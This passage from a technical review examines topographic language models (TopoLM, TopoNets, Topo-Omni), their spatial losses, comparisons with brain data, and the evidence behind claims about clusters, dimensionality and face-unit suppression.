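Rathi and colleagues also tested TopoLM on Brain-Score, a standard set of tests that measure how well a model's activity predicts human brain recordings. They predicted the recordings with the usual weighted sums of the model's activity and checked the predictions on held-out text. TopoLM averaged 0.78 across four datasets and the baseline averaged 0.80, a difference that was not statistically significant.

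The results show no consistent advantage for either model across the four datasets. TopoLM did better on recordings of people listening to stories and on a varied set of 1,000 six-word sentences, while the baseline did better on short passages and on electrode recordings. The datasets are small, with five participants in three of the four, and Rathi and colleagues used each model's best layer.

A second method compares which pairs of sentences produce similar activity, without fitting any weights. The baseline scored higher on this method, on average across three datasets. Rathi and colleagues advise caution because one very noisy dataset dominates the average. They also call the difference significant but report a p-value above 0.05, so one of those statements must be wrong.

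Neither method uses the positions of units, which is also true of Topoformer's alignment scores. The Brain-Score result therefore shows that adding the spatial loss removed little of the information that predicts brain activity, but it is not evidence that the model's spatial layout is brain-like.

### A test of the smoothness principle

Rathi and colleagues say their main goal was to learn whether the smoothness principle from vision extends to language. They were not trying to beat Topoformer on benchmarks. EPFL (2025) also presents the work as basic research into how clusters in the brain arise.

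This is a reasonable answer to complaints about the unconnected words or the slightly lower Brain-Score, because a simple principle can be right even when a small model that follows it gets many details wrong. It answers the problem of location less well. The spatial loss rewards smooth activity directly, so finding that TopoLM is smooth only shows that training worked. Testing the principle requires its other predictions, such as which distinctions form clusters, how large the clusters are and which ones lie side by side. The contrast between concrete and abstract words tests the first of these, but Rathi and colleagues have not compared the other two with human data.

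As of October 2026, no independent group appears to have repeated these comparisons. The closest later work, Topo-Omni, shares several authors with TopoLM. Anyone repeating the comparisons could blur the baseline to match the human data, making it a better reference for Moran's I.

Rathi and colleagues propose a more demanding test, in which researchers would run large amounts of text through TopoLM, look for clusters that nobody has reported in people, and use those clusters to choose stimuli for new fMRI experiments. In vision research, Mehrer and colleagues similarly used a topographic model to choose stimulation sites in monkeys. If TopoLM predicted a new cluster in the human language network and researchers then found it with fMRI, that would be stronger evidence than matching results that were already available when Rathi and colleagues built the model.

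## TopoNets and the smoothing of weights

TopoLM trains neighbouring units to respond alike, without directly constraining their weights. The TopoNets of Deb and colleagues, presented at the same conference, instead use a spatial loss called TopoLoss, which makes the incoming weights of neighbouring units similar and does not depend on the units' activity. In language models, Deb and colleagues use TopoLoss to arrange the hidden units of every MLP, which have no positions in TopoLM.

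### Blurring a weight matrix

A linear layer has a weight matrix with one row per output unit and one column per input. TopoLoss treats it as follows:

1. Place the output units on a sheet that is as close to square as possible. The first MLP matrix of GPT-Neo-125M has 3,072 output units, which fill a sheet of 48 by 64.
2. Stack each unit's incoming weights at its position. With 768 inputs, the sheet is 768 levels deep, and each level is a map of how strongly every unit reads one particular input.
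3. Blur each map by shrinking it to a third of its height and width and enlarging it again, which removes the finest detail.
4. Compare each map with its blurred copy, and reward the model for similarity.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, the dot product of two lists of numbers divided by the product of their lengths. Writing $m$ for a map, $\tilde m$ for its blurred copy and cos for their cosine similarity, the losses are

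$$L_{\text{topo}}=-\big(\text{average of }\cos(m,\tilde m)\text{ over all maps}\big),\qquad L=L_{\text{task}}+\tau L_{\text{topo}}$$

where τ is the spatial weight. The paper does not state outright that the average runs over maps, though its wording suggests this. If it ran over units, the loss would compare each unit's weights with the blurred weights at its position, which also rewards smoothness.

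Suppose six units stand in a row and we look at their weights from one input. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the blur replace each group of three weights with its average:

| Order of units | Weights | Blurred weights | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 3, 2, 1, −1, −2, −3 | 2, 2, 2, −2, −2, −2 | 0.93 |
| Mixed | 3, −2, 1, −3, 2, −1 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 0.31 |

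In the sorted row, the dot product is 24 and the lengths are √28 and √24, which gives 0.93. Both rows contain the same six weights, so sorting them reduces the spatial loss without changing what the MLP computes. But a real layer has 768 such maps that share one order of units, and an order that suits one input will usually not suit the others, so training has to change the weights too.

Cosine similarity ignores the size of the weights, so the model can't reduce the loss just by shrinking them. But it could reach the loss's minimum of −1 by giving every unit the same incoming weights. TopoLM's loss would not reward this, because it requires similarity to fall with distance. In a TopoNet, only the task loss keeps the units different. Deb and colleagues warn that a very high τ could produce a single cluster and limit what the model can learn.

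The idea for TopoLoss came from synaptic pruning, in which a developing brain grows too many connections and then removes the unnecessary ones. The analogy is loose, because TopoLoss removes no connections and only discourages fine variation across the sheet.

The released code, the Python package *TopoLoss* on PyPI, calculates the loss from the model alone, without text or images. Its example uses a blur factor of 8, so anyone reproducing the paper needs to change this to 3. The example also returns a loss of 0.84 for the last layer of an ordinary image network, so the code appears to use one minus the similarity, which trains a model exactly as the paper's loss does.

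### What a unit reads and how it responds

Before the nonlinear function, a hidden unit's activation is the dot product of its incoming weights with the layer's input, plus a bias. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs over some body of text, two units with weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ have activations that correlate at

$$r_{ij}=\frac{w_i^{\top}\Sigma\,w_j}{\sqrt{(w_i^{\top}\Sigma\,w_i)(w_j^{\top}\Sigma\,w_j)}}$$

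When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, $\Sigma$ cancels and the correlation equals the cosine similarity of the weights. Smoothing weights and smoothing activity are then equivalent. They also agree when two units have identical weights, because the units' activations before the nonlinear function correlate perfectly, whatever the inputs.

Otherwise, weight similarity and activation correlation can differ widely. Suppose two inputs vary equally and correlate at 0.9, and that unit A reads only the first and unit B only the second. Their weights have a cosine similarity of 0, but their activations correlate at 0.9. An activation loss would favor placing these units side by side, but TopoLoss would not.

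The opposite error is also possible. Units with weights (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so TopoLoss treats them as almost identical. But if the inputs are uncorrelated and the second has 20 times the standard deviation of the first, the second input dominates the units' activity, and they correlate at −0.6. Neighbours on a TopoNet's sheet could therefore respond in opposite ways.

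Biases add a smaller discrepancy because TopoLoss ignores them. Two neighbouring units may have the same input weights while one is active far more often than the other.

In practice the two kinds of smoothness seem to occur together. Deb and colleagues measured activity in the GPT-Neo models on 100,000 text samples from books and plotted the correlation between pairs of units against the distance between them on the sheet. They define smoothness as the difference between the highest and lowest correlation on this curve. Most TopoNets scored higher than a Topoformer, although the Topoformer figures came from the version trained on film reviews, which is a weak baseline.

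An advantage of using weights is that TopoLoss doesn't depend on how often a topic appears, whereas common text dominates the loss in TopoLM. Two hidden units that both put much of their weight on the direction in the residual stream that signals virology count as similar, however rarely virology appears. TopoLoss may therefore be better at grouping the units for a rare, specialised subject, which someone trying to remove a dangerous capability would need. Deb and colleagues did not test this.

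### A direct comparison in image networks

The best comparison of the two approaches comes from vision. Truong and Hasson (2026), in *Beyond topography*, trained matched image classifiers with a single topographic layer near the output. One loss penalised the distance between the incoming weights of adjacent units, and the other penalised adjacent units whose activations did not correlate. Neither loss is identical to TopoLoss or TopoLM's loss.

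In small networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs, the weight loss made the activations of neighbouring units slightly more correlated than the activation loss did, even though its formula does not include activations. In ResNet-34, a larger network, the Moran's I of activity was about 0.2 to 0.3 with the activation loss, about 0.40 to 0.72 with the weight loss, and near zero without a spatial loss.

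The activation loss did badly in ResNet-34 because almost every unit on the sheet became strongly correlated with every other. That satisfies a loss that compares only neighbouring units, but it doesn't produce separate regions. The weight loss kept strongly correlated units close together and left distant ones more independent.

This result doesn't show that TopoLM should have used weights. TopoLM's loss would score uniform correlation at about 0.5, no better than a random layout, so it discourages the solution that Truong and Hasson got with their activation loss. They deliberately avoided losses like TopoLM's because, they argued, penalising similarity between distant units trains the model to form localised clusters, so finding them is not a discovery. By this standard, separate clusters are somewhat more informative in a TopoNet than in TopoLM, because TopoLoss rewards smoothness without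 requiring distant units to differ.

### The language models and their first MLP matrix

Deb and colleagues trained two families of language model, both about the size of GPT-2 small:

| Model | Training text | Spatial weights (τ) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo-125M | Wikipedia | 0, 1, 5, 10, 50 |
| NanoGPT | 10 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu | 0, 0.5, 1, 50 |

The models with τ = 0 are the non-topographic baselines. NanoGPT was trained on the same amount of text as TopoLM, from the same collection. On a grammar test, the GPT-Neo TopoNets performed comparably to their baseline, and the NanoGPT TopoNets came close to theirs.

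These values of τ cover a wide range. If $L_{\text{topo}}$ is an average over layers, then at τ = 50, raising the average similarity by 0.02 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the next-token loss by 1. At τ = 1, even raising the similarity from 0.3 to the maximum of 1 reduces the total loss by only 0.7.

TopoLoss acts only on the first matrix of each MLP, which produces the hidden units. Deb and colleagues base this choice on earlier research describing MLPs as key-value memories that store a model's knowledge of the world. Attention weights, by contrast, are temporary, because the model recalculates them for every text.

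In the key-value description, a hidden unit's incoming weights are the key, which determines what activates the unit. Its outgoing weights are the value, which it adds to the residual stream when active. Applied to the first matrix, TopoLoss arranges only the keys. Similar inputs activate neighbouring units on the sheet, but those units may add quite different values to the stream. If knowledge lies mostly in the values, smoothing the first matrix is an indirect way to organise it. Deb and colleagues smoothed the last matrix of each MLP in their vision transformer instead, so the method can be applied to either matrix.

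Using hidden units also makes TopoLM's shuffling of positions unnecessary. Each MLP has its own hidden units, which training can order independently, so there is no shared map to copy. As in TopoLM, the location of a cluster in one layer therefore doesn't help to find a related one in the next.

The map is in the weights, so it also survives any fine-tuning that doesn't change them. Deb and colleagues fine-tuned the NanoGPT models on Shakespeare and on Python code with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices while keeping the original weights fixed. They added these matrices only to attention. The incoming weights of the hidden units therefore stayed the same, although the units' activity could change because attention now supplied different inputs.

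### Fewer independent dimensions

To find out how TopoLoss changes a model's representations, Deb and colleagues measured their effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies:

$$ED=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

Here $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the activations, and each gives the variance along one direction. If activity varies equally in four directions, the eigenvalues might be 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the result is 16/4 = 4. If nearly all the variance lies along one direction, with eigenvalues of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the result is about 1.2.

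If all $n$ units have the same variance, the formula reduces to

$$ED=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\overline{r^2}}$$

where $\overline{r^2}$ is the average squared correlation between pairs of different units. With 3,072 units, increasing this average from 0.01 to 0.05 reduces the effective dimensionality from 97 to 20. A loss that makes many units correlate with their neighbours will therefore tend to reduce it almost automatically.

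Effective dimensionality is still useful because it doesn't depend on how the units are arranged. Reordering a trained model's hidden units leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so a TopoNet with a lower effective dimensionality than its baseline must have learned different representations.

Deb and colleagues tested whether topographic models have lower dimensionality because they are smoother or because they perform worse. They measured the hidden units on 8,192 samples of web text. Across the language models, effective dimensionality had a correlation of −0.96 with smoothness (p = 0.0005) but only 0.37 with accuracy on the grammar test (p = 0.41). They concluded that topography, not performance, explains the reduction.

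The evidence for this is weaker than the correlation suggests. The p-values are consistent with a sample of seven models, which is the number of language TopoNets without the two baselines. The GPT-Neo models also depart from the pattern when the baseline is included. Deb and colleagues report in an appendix that their effective dimensionality rose between the baseline and τ = 1 and fell only from τ = 5 onwards.

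Over that higher range, dimensionality also fell as the models got worse at predicting web text. Raising τ changed both smoothness and prediction, so we can't use this family of models to separate the two explanations. The connection may not have shown up in the grammar test because the test only measures whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, which is a narrow part of how well it predicts text.

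Truong and Hasson's experiment with ResNet-34 raises another difficulty. They calculated effective dimensionality both from the raw activity and after rescaling the activity pattern for every image to the same length:

| Training | Accuracy | Raw effective dimensionality | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spatial loss | 0.892 | 52.9 | 51.6 |
| Activation loss, spatial weight 0.3 | 0.889 | 1.0 | 49.2 |
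| Activation loss, spatial weight 1 | 0.890 | 1.0 | 44.3 |
| Weight loss, spatial weight 0.3 | 0.893 | 38.1 | 37.2 |
| Weight loss, spatial weight 1 | 0.893 | 21.2 | 21.2 |

A network with only one useful dimension could hardly tell 100 kinds of object apart. With the activation loss, all the units rose and fell together from image to image, which obscured the smaller differences that identified the object. Rescaling removed this shared signal and restored most of the dimensions. With the weight loss, rescaling made almost no difference, so the representation really was more compact.

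Truong and Hasson point out that a reported drop in effective dimensionality does not necessarily mean that a topographic network has compressed its representations. Deb and colleagues don't report checking whether their language models did. Since TopoLoss acts on weights, the results in vision make genuine compression more likely, but they come from one layer of an image classifier. Compression might not make a capability easier to remove, because abilities with fewer independent directions available may have to share more of them.

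### Clusters by length of context

Most of the brain comparison for TopoNets concerns vision. For language, Deb and colleagues looked at what they call the temporal integration window, the length of text that influences a unit's response. They did not report tests comparing sentences with non-words or nouns with verbs. The TopoNets project page mentions category-selective regions in GPT-Neo but gives no measurements for them.

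To estimate the window, they used a method developed by other researchers, which swaps words in a text and measures how much each unit's response changes with the distance of the swap. They then fitted this curve:

$$\theta(\Delta)\approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a}+(1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance, and $\theta$ is the remaining influence, which is 1 at a distance of zero. The first term is a power law, which falls off slowly, and the second is an exponential, which falls off fast. The parameter $c$ sets the balance between them. With $a$ = 0.5 and $b$ = 1.5, the power-law part is 0.50 at a distance of 3 and 0.25 at 15, while the exponential part is 0.01 at 3 and practically zero at 15.

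In GPT-Neo TopoNets, exponential windows dominated the early layers and power-law windows the middle ones. Earlier research had found the same progression in ordinary language models, so it doesn't come from the spatial loss. TopoLoss does, however, group units with similar windows together. Deb and colleagues describe clusters with short exponential windows, clusters with long power-law windows, and another type that neither curve explains.

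They offer no explanation for this last type. The units' windows might follow the structure of the text, for example by resetting at the end of a sentence. A curve based only on distance would fit such units badly. The caption to their maps mentions "sentence-yoked" coefficients, but the formula has no term for them.

The maps are also hard to interpret, because Deb and colleagues say that a higher $a$ means a slower decline, but in their formula it means a faster one. With $a$ = 2, only 0.06 of the influence would remain at a distance of 3, compared with 0.50 when $a$ = 0.5. Their detailed maps show $a$ and $b$ but not the balance $c$, so a high value on the power-law map doesn't by itself identify a unit with a long window.

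Even if the labels are right, the clustering is not very surprising. A hidden unit's only input is the residual stream at the current token, so information about earlier words reaches it only if attention has already moved it there. Neighbours with nearly the same incoming weights pick up nearly the same information and will usually have the same window. Almost any property of the hidden units would cluster for this reason. Deb and colleagues show maps of the baseline for comparison but give no clustering score for the windows in either model.

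### How far the windows match language cortex

The biological evidence that Deb and colleagues cite includes electrode recordings by Regev and colleagues, in which populations with different windows were partly interleaved. A TopoNet's sheet also has patches with different windows side by side. The brain recordings and the TopoNets both show three types, but this is probably a coincidence, since the brain's third type is the intermediate window, which did not replicate reliably, and the TopoNets' third type is the one that the curves do not fit.

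They also cite fMRI studies in which people listened to a story and to scrambled versions of it. An area that responds consistently only when whole paragraphs are intact must combine information over a long time. According to *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, the areas sensitive to paragraphs and longer structure resemble the default mode network or the network for social cognition, which are both separate from the core language network. Part of the cited hierarchy of windows therefore spans different brain networks and isn't evidence of clusters within language cortex.

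Deb and colleagues overstate their result when they call it the first in a topographic language model to reproduce the experimental findings on clusters of time windows. They did not fit any brain recordings for language or compare the sizes and positions of the clusters with human data, though they do say that more precise correspondences need further work. So far, the resemblance is that the model and the brain both contain units with short and long windows, and that units with similar windows tend to be neighbours.

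A proper test would use the models to predict brain recordings. *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain* did this with ordinary language models, and checked the match between layer order and the timing of brain activity against 100,000 random reorderings of the layers. With TopoNets, one could test whether the long-window clusters predict the electrodes where activity builds up over a sentence better than the short-window clusters do. A positive result would still only concern what the units respond to. Comparing the layouts of the model and the brain would also require the positions of the electrodes.

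## Topo-Omni and the sheet added to a pretrained model

TopoLM and the language versions of TopoNets are about as large as GPT-2 small and were trained from scratch. For Topo-Omni (June 2026), AlKhamissi and colleagues instead took a much larger pretrained model that handled text, pictures, sound and video, added a sheet, and fine-tuned the model briefly with a spatial loss. When they suppressed a small share of the face-selective units in the resulting clusters, the model almost stopped recognising faces. But this result concerns vision rather than language, and a version of the model trained without the spatial loss might well behave the same way.

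### A projection after every layer

Topo-Omni was built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. The *Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes separate encoders for perception and a large language model that processes the long sequences they produce. The vision and audio encoders have 32 layers each, and the language model has 36. The language model, called the "Thinker" in Qwen's Thinker-Talker architecture, takes in the encoders' output along with any text and generates a text answer.

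After each of these 100 layers, AlKhamissi and colleagues insert a square matrix $W_l$. It multiplies a token's residual stream vector $h$ and produces a list $s$ of the same length, with one value for each position on that layer's part of the sheet. A second matrix, the pseudo-inverse $W_l^{+}$, turns the sheet values back into a vector for the next layer:

$$s=W_l\,h,\qquad h'=W_l^{+}s$$

A pseudo-inverse reverses the effect of a matrix as far as possible, and completely if the matrix loses no information. Each $W_l$ starts as the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. In a layer 2,000 units wide, that noise changes the length of a vector by at most about 9 per cent. The sheet therefore starts as nearly a copy of the stream, and the model works as it did before.

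TopoLM's sheets show only what each layer adds to the residual stream, whereas Topo-Omni's show the accumulated stream. Everything Topo-Omni computes must pass through the sheet to reach the next layer, so changing a unit can affect information from all earlier layers, although later layers can still add that information back.

The layers lie end to end in order, forming one strip for each of the three components. The vision and audio strips sit side by side, with the language strip on top. The spatial loss uses the same formula as TopoLM's, averaged over 100 random neighbourhoods at each training step. A neighbourhood can cross from one layer into the next, or from vision into audio, so the loss encourages related units from different layers and senses to lie together. This was not possible with TopoLM's separate sheets. Neighbouring vision and audio units still can't exchange signals, because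 the two streams first meet in the language module.

The Topo-Omni paper does not mention the shuffling of positions that TopoLM needed. Every $W_l$ starts near the identity, so a given coordinate begins at the same relative position in every layer of a component. The model could therefore apparently take the shortcut of copying one map from layer to layer.

Unlike TopoLM, Topo-Omni averages each unit's activity over two seconds of video before computing correlations, to match the timing of fMRI. AlKhamissi and colleagues also trained its sheet on tokens from pictures and sound, not on written text. The distinctions between single words that produced TopoLM's noun and verb clusters therefore had little direct influence on Topo-Omni's layout.

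### Learning from its own captions

To keep the model's abilities intact, AlKhamissi and colleagues used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own earlier output. They took 4,364 videos from a large public collection and asked the unmodified Qwen model questions such as what action each one showed. Its answers became the training targets. The task loss is the usual next-token loss on these captions, so it penalises Topo-Omni for drifting away from the original model's behaviour. The total loss is

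$$L=L_{\text{task}}+20\,L_{\text{spatial}}$$

If the spatial loss starts at about 0.5, as in TopoLM, it contributes 10 to the total. The task loss should be far smaller, because the model starts by predicting text it generated itself. Early in training, the spatial term therefore influences the model more than the task loss does.

The non-topographic baseline is the same Qwen model fine-tuned on the same captions without the spatial loss.

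The training set is tiny compared with TopoLM's 10 billion tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues list this as a limitation and don't know how the spatial loss would behave with far more data. A specialised subject that appears in none of the videos also had no direct influence on where the units that respond to it ended up.

### Nine localizers

To look for clusters, AlKhamissi and colleagues mostly used a localizer that Marvi and colleagues designed for people. It pairs videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects or written words with unrelated sounds, so one short session can locate many brain areas. For the cognitive networks, AlKhamissi and colleagues instead gave the language module the material as text.

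They report the strength of each preference as d′, which is usually the difference between the mean responses to two kinds of stimuli divided by the standard deviation of the responses. Unlike a t-value, d′ doesn't grow with the number of stimuli. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, d′ determines the chance that a random stimulus of the preferred kind produces a stronger response than a random stimulus of the other kind. That chance, calculated here from d′, would be 50 per cent with no selectivity.

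| Region | Localizer contrast | d′ | Chance that the preferred stimulus wins | Correlation with human response profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Faces and objects | 0.36 | 60% | 0.88 |
| Scenes | Scenes and objects | 0.21 | 56% | 0.63 (not significant) |
| Bodies | Body parts and objects | 0.21 | 56% | 0.38 (not significant) |
| Written words | Words and objects | 0.19 | 55% | 0.61 (not significant) |
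| Objects | Objects and words | 0.14 | 54% | 0.89 |
| Speech | Spoken non-words and scrambled speech | 0.19 | 55% | 0.69 |
| Language | Sentences and non-words | 1.39 | 84% | Not reported |
| Multiple demand | Arithmetic and questions about stories | 0.54 | 65% | Not reported |
| Theory of mind | False beliefs and outdated photographs | 0.15 | 54% | Not reported |

The multiple-demand network is a set of frontal and parietal areas that become active during many kinds of difficult tasks. The theory-of-mind network responds when people reason about what others think. Its localizer compares responses to questions about someone's mistaken belief with responses to questions about a photograph that no longer matches the world. The photograph questions need similar logic but don't require reasoning about what someone thinks.

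These preferences are weak except for language and multiple demand. All are significant at p < 0.001, but the tests treat several hundred units as independent observations, and neighbouring units on a smooth sheet are not independent, so the d′ values are a better guide than the p-values. For theory of mind, no unit passed the 0.001 significance threshold that AlKhamissi and colleagues used to map the other regions, so they relaxed it to 0.05.

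The spatial loss doesn't seem to be the reason the language network stands out. In their supplement, AlKhamissi and colleagues ran the same localizers on the baseline and found selective populations of similar size and strength. Qwen's model was evidently already selective for sentences. As with TopoLM, some of this selectivity may also reflect the odd way a tokenizer splits non-words.

Topo-Omni's selective units formed large connected clusters, while the baseline's were scattered. Topo-Omni also beat the baseline for every localizer on island Moran's I, the score that Rathi and colleagues calculated within islands of significant units. The margin was large for vision and sound but much smaller for language, multiple demand and theory of mind. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute the smaller margins to testing those networks with text after training the sheet on pictures and sound. Although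 the language network has the strongest selectivity of the nine, the evidence that the spatial loss arranged it is therefore comparatively weak.

These scores are useful only for comparing the two models. Before drawing the maps for this comparison, AlKhamissi and colleagues discarded units that weren't significant and blurred the rest with a filter 4 mm wide, on a sheet where units are 1 mm apart. Both steps make any map look more clustered. The sheets in the main part of the paper have an 8 mm blur, four times as wide as TopoLM's.

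They compared the models' clustering directly with the human brain's for one more contrast, between human voices and other sounds, using recordings from 218 people. Topo-Omni's clustering was not significantly weaker than the brain's (p = 0.85), while the baseline's was (p < 0.001). The first p-value fits a one-sided test, which can't detect clustering that is too strong. The degrees of freedom suggest that Topo-Omni had 79 islands of voice-selective units and the baseline had 418.

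Some of the sheet's apparent organisation is built in. The audio encoder showed almost no selectivity for faces or scenes, which is expected because it never receives images. AlKhamissi and colleagues also restricted their search for visual categories to the vision encoder, as neuroscientists restrict theirs to visual cortex. Without that restriction, the same categories produced selective regions in the language module too.

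The vision encoder also has smooth maps of the visual field, in which neighbouring units prefer similar directions and distances from the centre. This is slightly surprising, because a vision transformer applies the same units to every patch of the image. A unit's preference for one part of the image probably depends on the position information that the encoder adds to each patch. The maps have no pinwheels. In the audio encoder, units that prefer similar pitches tend to be neighbours, but they don't form the single gradient from low to high found in human auditory cortex. AlKhamissi and colleagues blurred the visual maps before assigning preferences and do not report the same maps for the baseline, so it's hard to say how much of this smoothness the spatial loss produced.

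### Response profiles and brain predictivity

The last column of the table compares how strongly each region responds to the localizer's ten conditions in the model and in six people. The agreement looks excellent for faces and objects. AlKhamissi and colleagues report an average of 0.75 over four visual regions, but this leaves out the body region, which lowers the average to 0.68 when included.

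A high correlation over ten conditions can also come from just one of them. Suppose a region in the model and its human counterpart both score 2 for faces, and their responses to the other nine conditions vary independently around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. The two profiles share only the response to faces, but they typically correlate at about 0.8. The localizer selects for a strong response to faces in both the model and the brain, so part of the agreement is guaranteed. When AlKhamissi and colleagues instead used rank correlations, which limit the influence of one extreme value, the match for faces was no longer significant.

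On that rank measure, Topo-Omni averaged 0.51 across six regions and the baseline averaged 0.49. Topo-Omni's response profiles were closer to people's for faces, scenes and objects, while the baseline's were closer for written words, bodies and speech. The resemblance therefore comes from the pretrained model, with no measurable contribution from the spatial loss.

Tests of how well the models predict brain activity led to the same conclusion. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared Topo-Omni, the baseline and the original Qwen model using recordings from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. They predicted activity in twelve areas of visual cortex from weighted sums of model units. For each type of area, they used the 10 per cent of units most selective for the matching category.

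| Area | Topo-Omni | Baseline | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face area (FFA-1) | 0.742 | 0.740 | 0.738 |
| Scene area (PPA) | 0.821 | 0.820 | 0.821 |
| Body area (EBA) | 0.740 | 0.739 | 0.739 |
| Occipital word area (OWFA) | 0.593 | 0.597 | 0.598 |

The occipital word area was the only one of the twelve with a significant difference, though a negligible one. Accuracy on OmniBench, a test that combines pictures, sound and text, was also nearly the same in all three models.

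AlKhamissi and colleagues do not report testing how well the model predicts responses in the brain's language areas. For the three cognitive networks, they show the model's responses next to human ones without calculating a correlation.

### Two networks proposed by the model

AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for new brain clusters, as Rathi and colleagues had proposed, but with film clips instead of text. Their human data came from brain scans of 83 people watching 49 short clips.

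The researchers cut the clips into two-second segments and used a separate model, built to measure similarity of meaning, to sort the segments into a tree of ever smaller groups. For each group, they compared the response of every Topo-Omni unit to that group with its response to everything else, and took the median t-value over all units as the group's score. They kept splitting as long as the smaller groups scored higher. They then checked whether any part of the human brain responded more to the segments in a group than to the rest.

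This procedure recovered the expected group of faces, which was associated with activity in the lower temporal lobe, though not exactly where face areas usually lie. It also produced two groups that AlKhamissi and colleagues believe are new, one of animals and one of natural landscapes. Both were associated with activity in prefrontal cortex, mainly on the right.

The evidence for new brain networks is weak. According to the supplement, all 105 landscape segments came from one clip about mountain biking, and all 135 animal segments came from one clip of a nature documentary. Each contrast therefore compares a few minutes of one film with the other films. The music, pace or excitement of the mountain biking clip could explain the difference as well as the landscape. With 83 participants and about 82,000 points on the cortical surface, a significant difference somewhere between one film and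 the others is also likely, regardless of the model's predictions. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that the finding comes from a single dataset and needs testing with independent stimuli.

Topography also played little part in the discovery. A median over all units does not depend on their positions, so shuffling the whole sheet would have given the same groups. AlKhamissi and colleagues write that a non-topographic version of the model could be used for this purpose. A stronger test, which they did not try, would be whether two groups with adjacent clusters on the sheet also activate adjacent areas of cortex.

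### Suppressing and driving the face units

For the interventions, AlKhamissi and colleagues adapted a method for steering ordinary language models. They first compute a vector $v_c$ for each category $c$, which is the average activity for stimuli of that category minus the average for all others. They then add a multiple of this vector to a chosen set of units while the model runs:

$$a' = a+\lambda\,v_c$$

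Within the region that the localizer found, a positive λ drives the most selective units towards the category and a negative λ suppresses them.

When AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed the top 10 per cent of face-selective units in the vision encoder, face recognition fell to nearly zero. The task was to tell that a picture showed a face, not whose face it was. Recognition of bodies, scenes and objects remained largely intact. When they suppressed the regions for bodies, scenes or objects instead, face recognition fell only modestly.

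AlKhamissi and colleagues varied the share of units they drove from 5 to 30 per cent. They report on their project page that driving 15 per cent of the face region was enough to make the model answer "face" for almost any input. Driving the other regions had similar but much weaker effects.

These effects are large, and the first experiment is selective, as a useful lesion must be. But the paper goes too far in concluding that the face units are both necessary and sufficient for perceiving faces, because this kind of suppression doesn't switch units off. Suppose a unit averages 0.9 for faces and 0.5 for everything else. Its entry in $v_c$ is 0.4, and with λ = −1 its averages become 0.5 and 0.1. The unit still responds more to faces than to other things, by the same amount. Suppression moves the activity to a range that later layers no longer identify as a face, but the information is still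 there, and adding the same vector back would restore the ability completely.

The near-zero score suggests the same thing. If the model had to choose among the four categories and had only lost the information, it should still have picked "face" about a quarter of the time. Scoring close to zero means that it was pushed towards the other answers. Setting the units to their average values would remove the differences between stimuli and better test whether the units are necessary.

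The controls don't show that the location of the suppressed units matters. Suppressing the scene region uses the scene vector on scene units, so it differs from the face experiment in both the units and the direction of the change. Testing this would require applying a change of the same size to randomly chosen units. AlKhamissi and colleagues also report only how suppressing the other regions affected face recognition, so it's unclear whether suppressing the scene region prevents the model from recognising scenes.

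More importantly for judging the sheet's value, the Topo-Omni paper chose its target units by selectivity, not position. It argues that the spatial loss makes the targets compact, which is probably true of most of them. But the same rule would select the same share of units in the baseline, where they are scattered, and a unit's position on the sheet doesn't affect the forward pass. Removing a contiguous patch is a harder test because a patch also contains units that are less selective or do something else. Nobody has reported this test for Topo-Omni.

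The supplement compares Topo-Omni with the baseline on clustering and response profiles, but not on suppression. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that functional localizers allow similar interventions in non-topographic models. The baseline has face-selective units in similar numbers and of similar strength, so there is no obvious reason why suppressing them would fail. The experiments therefore show that face-selective units influence the model's outputs, but not that the spatial loss made those units easier to isolate.

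All these interventions were also in the vision encoder. AlKhamissi and colleagues didn't suppress or drive the language, multiple-demand or theory-of-mind networks, so Topo-Omni provides no causal evidence about language clusters.

### Reordering or reorganizing

In TopoLM, the spatial loss acts directly on the layers' outputs. In Topo-Omni, the matrix $W_l$ maps a layer's output to the sheet, and it can make the sheet smooth without changing the model's computation. As long as $W_l$ is invertible, $W_l^{+}$ undoes it exactly, and the next layer receives the same input as it would without a sheet.

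Take two coordinates of the stream, $a$ and $b$, which vary independently and by equal amounts. Suppose that $W_l$ has learned to produce two neighbouring sheet units from them:

$$s_1=a+0.5\,b,\qquad s_2=0.5\,a+b$$

These two units correlate at 0.8, although $a$ and $b$ don't correlate at all. If $a$ = 2 and $b$ = −1, the units' values on the sheet are 1.5 and 0. The inverse recovers $a$ as (1.5 − 0.5 × 0)/0.75 = 2 and $b$ as (0 − 0.5 × 1.5)/0.75 = −1. The neighbours have become similar, but the model's output hasn't changed.

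This gives training more freedom than sorting the hidden units of an MLP, which can only rearrange them. $W_l$ can also mix coordinates, so a unit on the sheet need not correspond to any single coordinate of the original model. The simplest mixture would combine each coordinate with its neighbours, which would build the blur of readout sampling into the model. This blur can't fully explain Topo-Omni's clusters, because the baseline's maps stayed scattered even after blurring. A full matrix can also collect signals about faces from anywhere in the stream into one patch.

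The task loss doesn't discourage this, because the captions don't depend on $W_l$ being invertible. The spatial term is large early in training, so changing the projections is an easy way to reduce the total loss. The model's own weights presumably changed too, since AlKhamissi and colleagues describe fine-tuning the whole model and trained a baseline without the spatial loss for comparison. They don't report how much of the smoothness comes from the projections and how much from the model's own weights.

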